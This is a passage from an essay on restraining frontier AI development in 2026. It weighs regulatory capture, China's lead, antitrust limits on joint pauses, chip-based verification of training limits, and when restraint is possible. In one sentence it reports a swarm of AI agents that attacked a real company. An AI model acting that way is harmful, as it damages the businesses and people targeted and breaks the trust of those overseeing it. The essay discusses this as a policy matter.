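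In a 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, OpenAI defended building it partly by arguing that stopping it would be dangerous and difficult. The post said a halt would require something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. It also suggested limiting how fast AI abilities could grow each year, so OpenAI had raised the idea of a slowdown well before 2026. In 2026 it paused its own work and said what it lost by pausing, neither of which it had done before. Altman admitted in November that this was not a natural position for him.

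None of this had produced a binding limit by early December. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column that Ya Libnan republished, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September was voluntary. *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported on 3 December that lawmakers in Washington and many states were drafting rules.

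Eleven weeks is very little time for Congress to pass a law on a new subject, so this is weak evidence that legal restraint will fail. Democrats also did well in November's midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But slow government is a serious problem when the technology advances quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, Tolkien's giant walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello.

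### Regulatory capture and the stock market

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the developers want rules for their own benefit. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) records. Regulatory capture means that companies come to control their own regulation. Sacks argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large laboratory can afford and a start-up can't. He also expects a federal testing agency to make companies queue, as Americans do for driving licences.

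Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. Legislators can remove much of this burden by exempting small companies. The California and New York laws that Anthropic supported apply their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same cost would be 2% or less. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok also argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public, and much of the public distrusts the industry.

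The charge of regulatory capture is a poor argument that coordination will fail. If rules would protect the leading companies from competitors, those companies, whose restraint matters most, have a selfish reason to agree to the rules and obey them. Sacks may still be right that the result would be bad for start-ups.

Sacks would rather the developers slowed down on their own and asked for nothing in return. He wants product liability to discipline them by letting people harmed by AI sue, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but doubt that it is enough. A court can make a company pay only after the harm is done, and only as much as the company has. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, its owners have no financial reason to guard against the excess.

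Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official with the power to block training could use it to hurt a political enemy or help a friend. That is a good reason to let companies appeal to a court and to require the agency to publish its evidence, but no rule could remove the risk completely.

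Others distrust the timing. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, within days of confidentially filing to list its shares, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days after the shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. After the listing, Amodei presented much the same fact as leadership on safety.

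This shows that Anthropic knew how to use its delay. It also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to prosecution or lawsuits. The rise in the share price is hard to interpret because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that same day, so funds tracking them had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote.

### China

Sacks also says China will win if America makes its developers wait for approval. The effect of waiting depends on how long the delay is. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a twelve-month lead, or nearly a quarter of a six-month one.

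A permanent waiting period would erode more of the American lead. If each generation took 120 days and the rule added a 90-day wait, American developers would move at 57% of their former pace. If Chinese developers ignored the rule and kept to America's former pace, they would catch up after L/(1 − 0.57) months, where L is the American lead in months. A six-month lead would last about 14 months, and a twelve-month lead about 28. These figures are pessimistic because American researchers could do other work during the wait and Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from. Even so, the United States would have a year or more to seek an agreement with China, and Congress could repeal the rule if the talks failed.

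Amodei wants the United States to pursue such talks while also keeping chips from China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This gives officials some practice in exchanging information that both sides would prefer to keep secret, though it falls far short of limiting what either side builds. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly if the measure is whether China could keep advancing the frontier by itself. If he is right, fear of China is a reason to keep a pause short or monitor it closely, but a much weaker reason to reject one.

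### Competition law

Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce usually break the law, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this defence. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing to hold back a technology, though they had not fixed prices. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

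A private agreement between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to skip a generation of models could face a similar challenge. The companies would have a stronger argument than the engineers, since a disaster might harm people all over the world, but they would be taking a legal risk because a court might disagree. Each company may still pause on its own, and all of them may ask Congress for a law that either requires the pause or exempts an agreement approved by regulators from competition law. Competition law therefore hinders conditional restraint between companies and gives them a reason to prefer legal restraint.

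### Checking that developers have stopped

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original plan to begin pretraining in November, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it does begin. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and was now using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Employees do provide a check, since some at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models altogether, but a rival government is unlikely to rely on them for its security.

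Embedded evaluators would be a better check. Anthropic has begun to work with some, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full access of an employee, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Even with full access, an evaluator could confirm fairly easily that a large training run hasn't started, but would find it much harder to confirm that nobody is using a new model to make later models more capable. This is because Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, which overlaps with work on capabilities.

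Inspectors could check large training runs by tracking how developers use their chips. Suppose an agreement forbids any run of more than 10^27 calculations, and a developer has a million chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. If it used all of them, it would pass the limit in about 29 days. If it secretly diverted 5% of them, it would need about 19 months. So inspectors who could account for 95% of the chips would have well over a year to find the rest. They would still miss better methods that let developers do more with fewer calculations, so the limit would need regular revision.

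### Where people can interrupt the imperative

Winner's imperative is conditional, so people can restrain a technology by changing the end it serves, choosing another means to that end, or withholding something the technology needs. AI developers usually present the need for chips, power and capital as pressure to expand, but others could refuse to provide any of them.

Developers could achieve some of their aims with specialised AI. Amodei trained as a biologist and writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would become the most effective way to find new treatments. In *Stop!*, a plea to everyone building frontier AI, Ralston (2026) answers that medicine can progress with specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which don't require self-improving AI or general superintelligence. This seems right for some problems, though a general system might solve others that nobody has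 thought to build a specialised one for. Specialised systems wouldn't help developers who want to stay ahead of China, because their aim is to have the most powerful AI.

Chips are the most promising input to control, because so few companies can make the best ones or the machines that print them. But governments use this control mainly against each other. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten American export restrictions, partly by tracking more closely where Nvidia's chips go after they leave the country. In late November, legislators were trying to add the bills to a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. The three bills are meant to slow America's rivals. The tracking records could also help inspectors verify a limit that applied to American companies too, but none of the bills would impose one.

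Control over chips also weakens with time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, as Epoch AI's data suggest, regulators would have to cut the permitted amount at the same rate to keep that ability out of reach. The limit would soon affect universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant companies. Withholding chips can therefore give people years to reach an agreement or solve a technical problem, but a permanent ban would become steadily harder to maintain.

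Electricity and capital are weaker points of control. When a town refuses a data centre, the company can often build it somewhere else. Investors could in principle refuse to finance dangerous research, but index funds buy a company's shares because of its size, regardless of what it does. Lenders and insurers may have more influence, since they can ask for proof of safety before each new project.

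Winner's account helps to find where restraint could work, but it doesn't identify anyone who wants to impose it. The people best able to withhold what AI needs often profit from supplying it. Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips AI runs on, told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition".

### Whether waiting makes restraint harder

Winner's account seems to imply that restraint becomes more expensive the longer people put it off, because each investment adds to what they lose by stopping. This is true of a long halt, because developers now have data centres to pay for and shareholders to satisfy.

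Developers held back more in 2026 than in 2024, even though their commitments were larger than ever. One reason is that they earned more, and a company with many paying customers can live on sales of its current model while it postpones the next one for six weeks. The other is that they had seen more of the danger. By the autumn of 2026 they were responding to a swarm of agents that had attacked a real company, whereas in 2023 they had only arguments to go on.

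David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described this difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. Winner's account explains why it becomes hard to change, but someone who concludes from it that the best time to stop is always now overlooks how little people know early on. A government can reduce the problem by deciding early what evidence would lead it to act and by keeping the means to act in place. Anthropic's June proposal for a pause mechanism that developers build before they need it had this advantage.

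### Systems already in use

A joint halt to training would leave existing models running. Hospitals, banks and software companies that depend on these models would still need to keep using them, but that doesn't require anyone to train a more powerful one.

Security may be an exception. Amodei argues that AI is among the best tools for defending against AI that criminals misuse or careless developers build. If attackers keep getting better models, defenders will need better ones too, and a halt that bound only the defenders would leave them exposed. A joint halt would bind both, but unless it also covered the makers of open-weight models, they would presumably catch up with the halted developers within several months, giving attackers roughly what defenders have. An agreement would need to cover how developers release and protect existing models, as well as how they train new ones.

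Some consequences of existing models would continue regardless of any agreement among developers. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency group to review it, and that review would have been needed even if every laboratory had stopped training that day.

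### A general moratorium

In 1977 Winner considered a general moratorium unthinkable. The only example he had of a moratorium was the biologists' brief pause over recombinant DNA. His theory didn't require such pessimism, since it leaves people free to reconsider a technology they have chosen.

He was right about moratoriums on technology in general, which nobody in power has proposed, but he would have been wrong about narrower ones. By the end of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies had asked for legal limits on their own most advanced work, and more than a thousand of their employees had asked for a way to slow the whole field. Few developers would have supported a proposal that December to stop all AI research, but a legislator could have quoted Amodei in support of blocking the training of any model whose safeguards had fallen behind.
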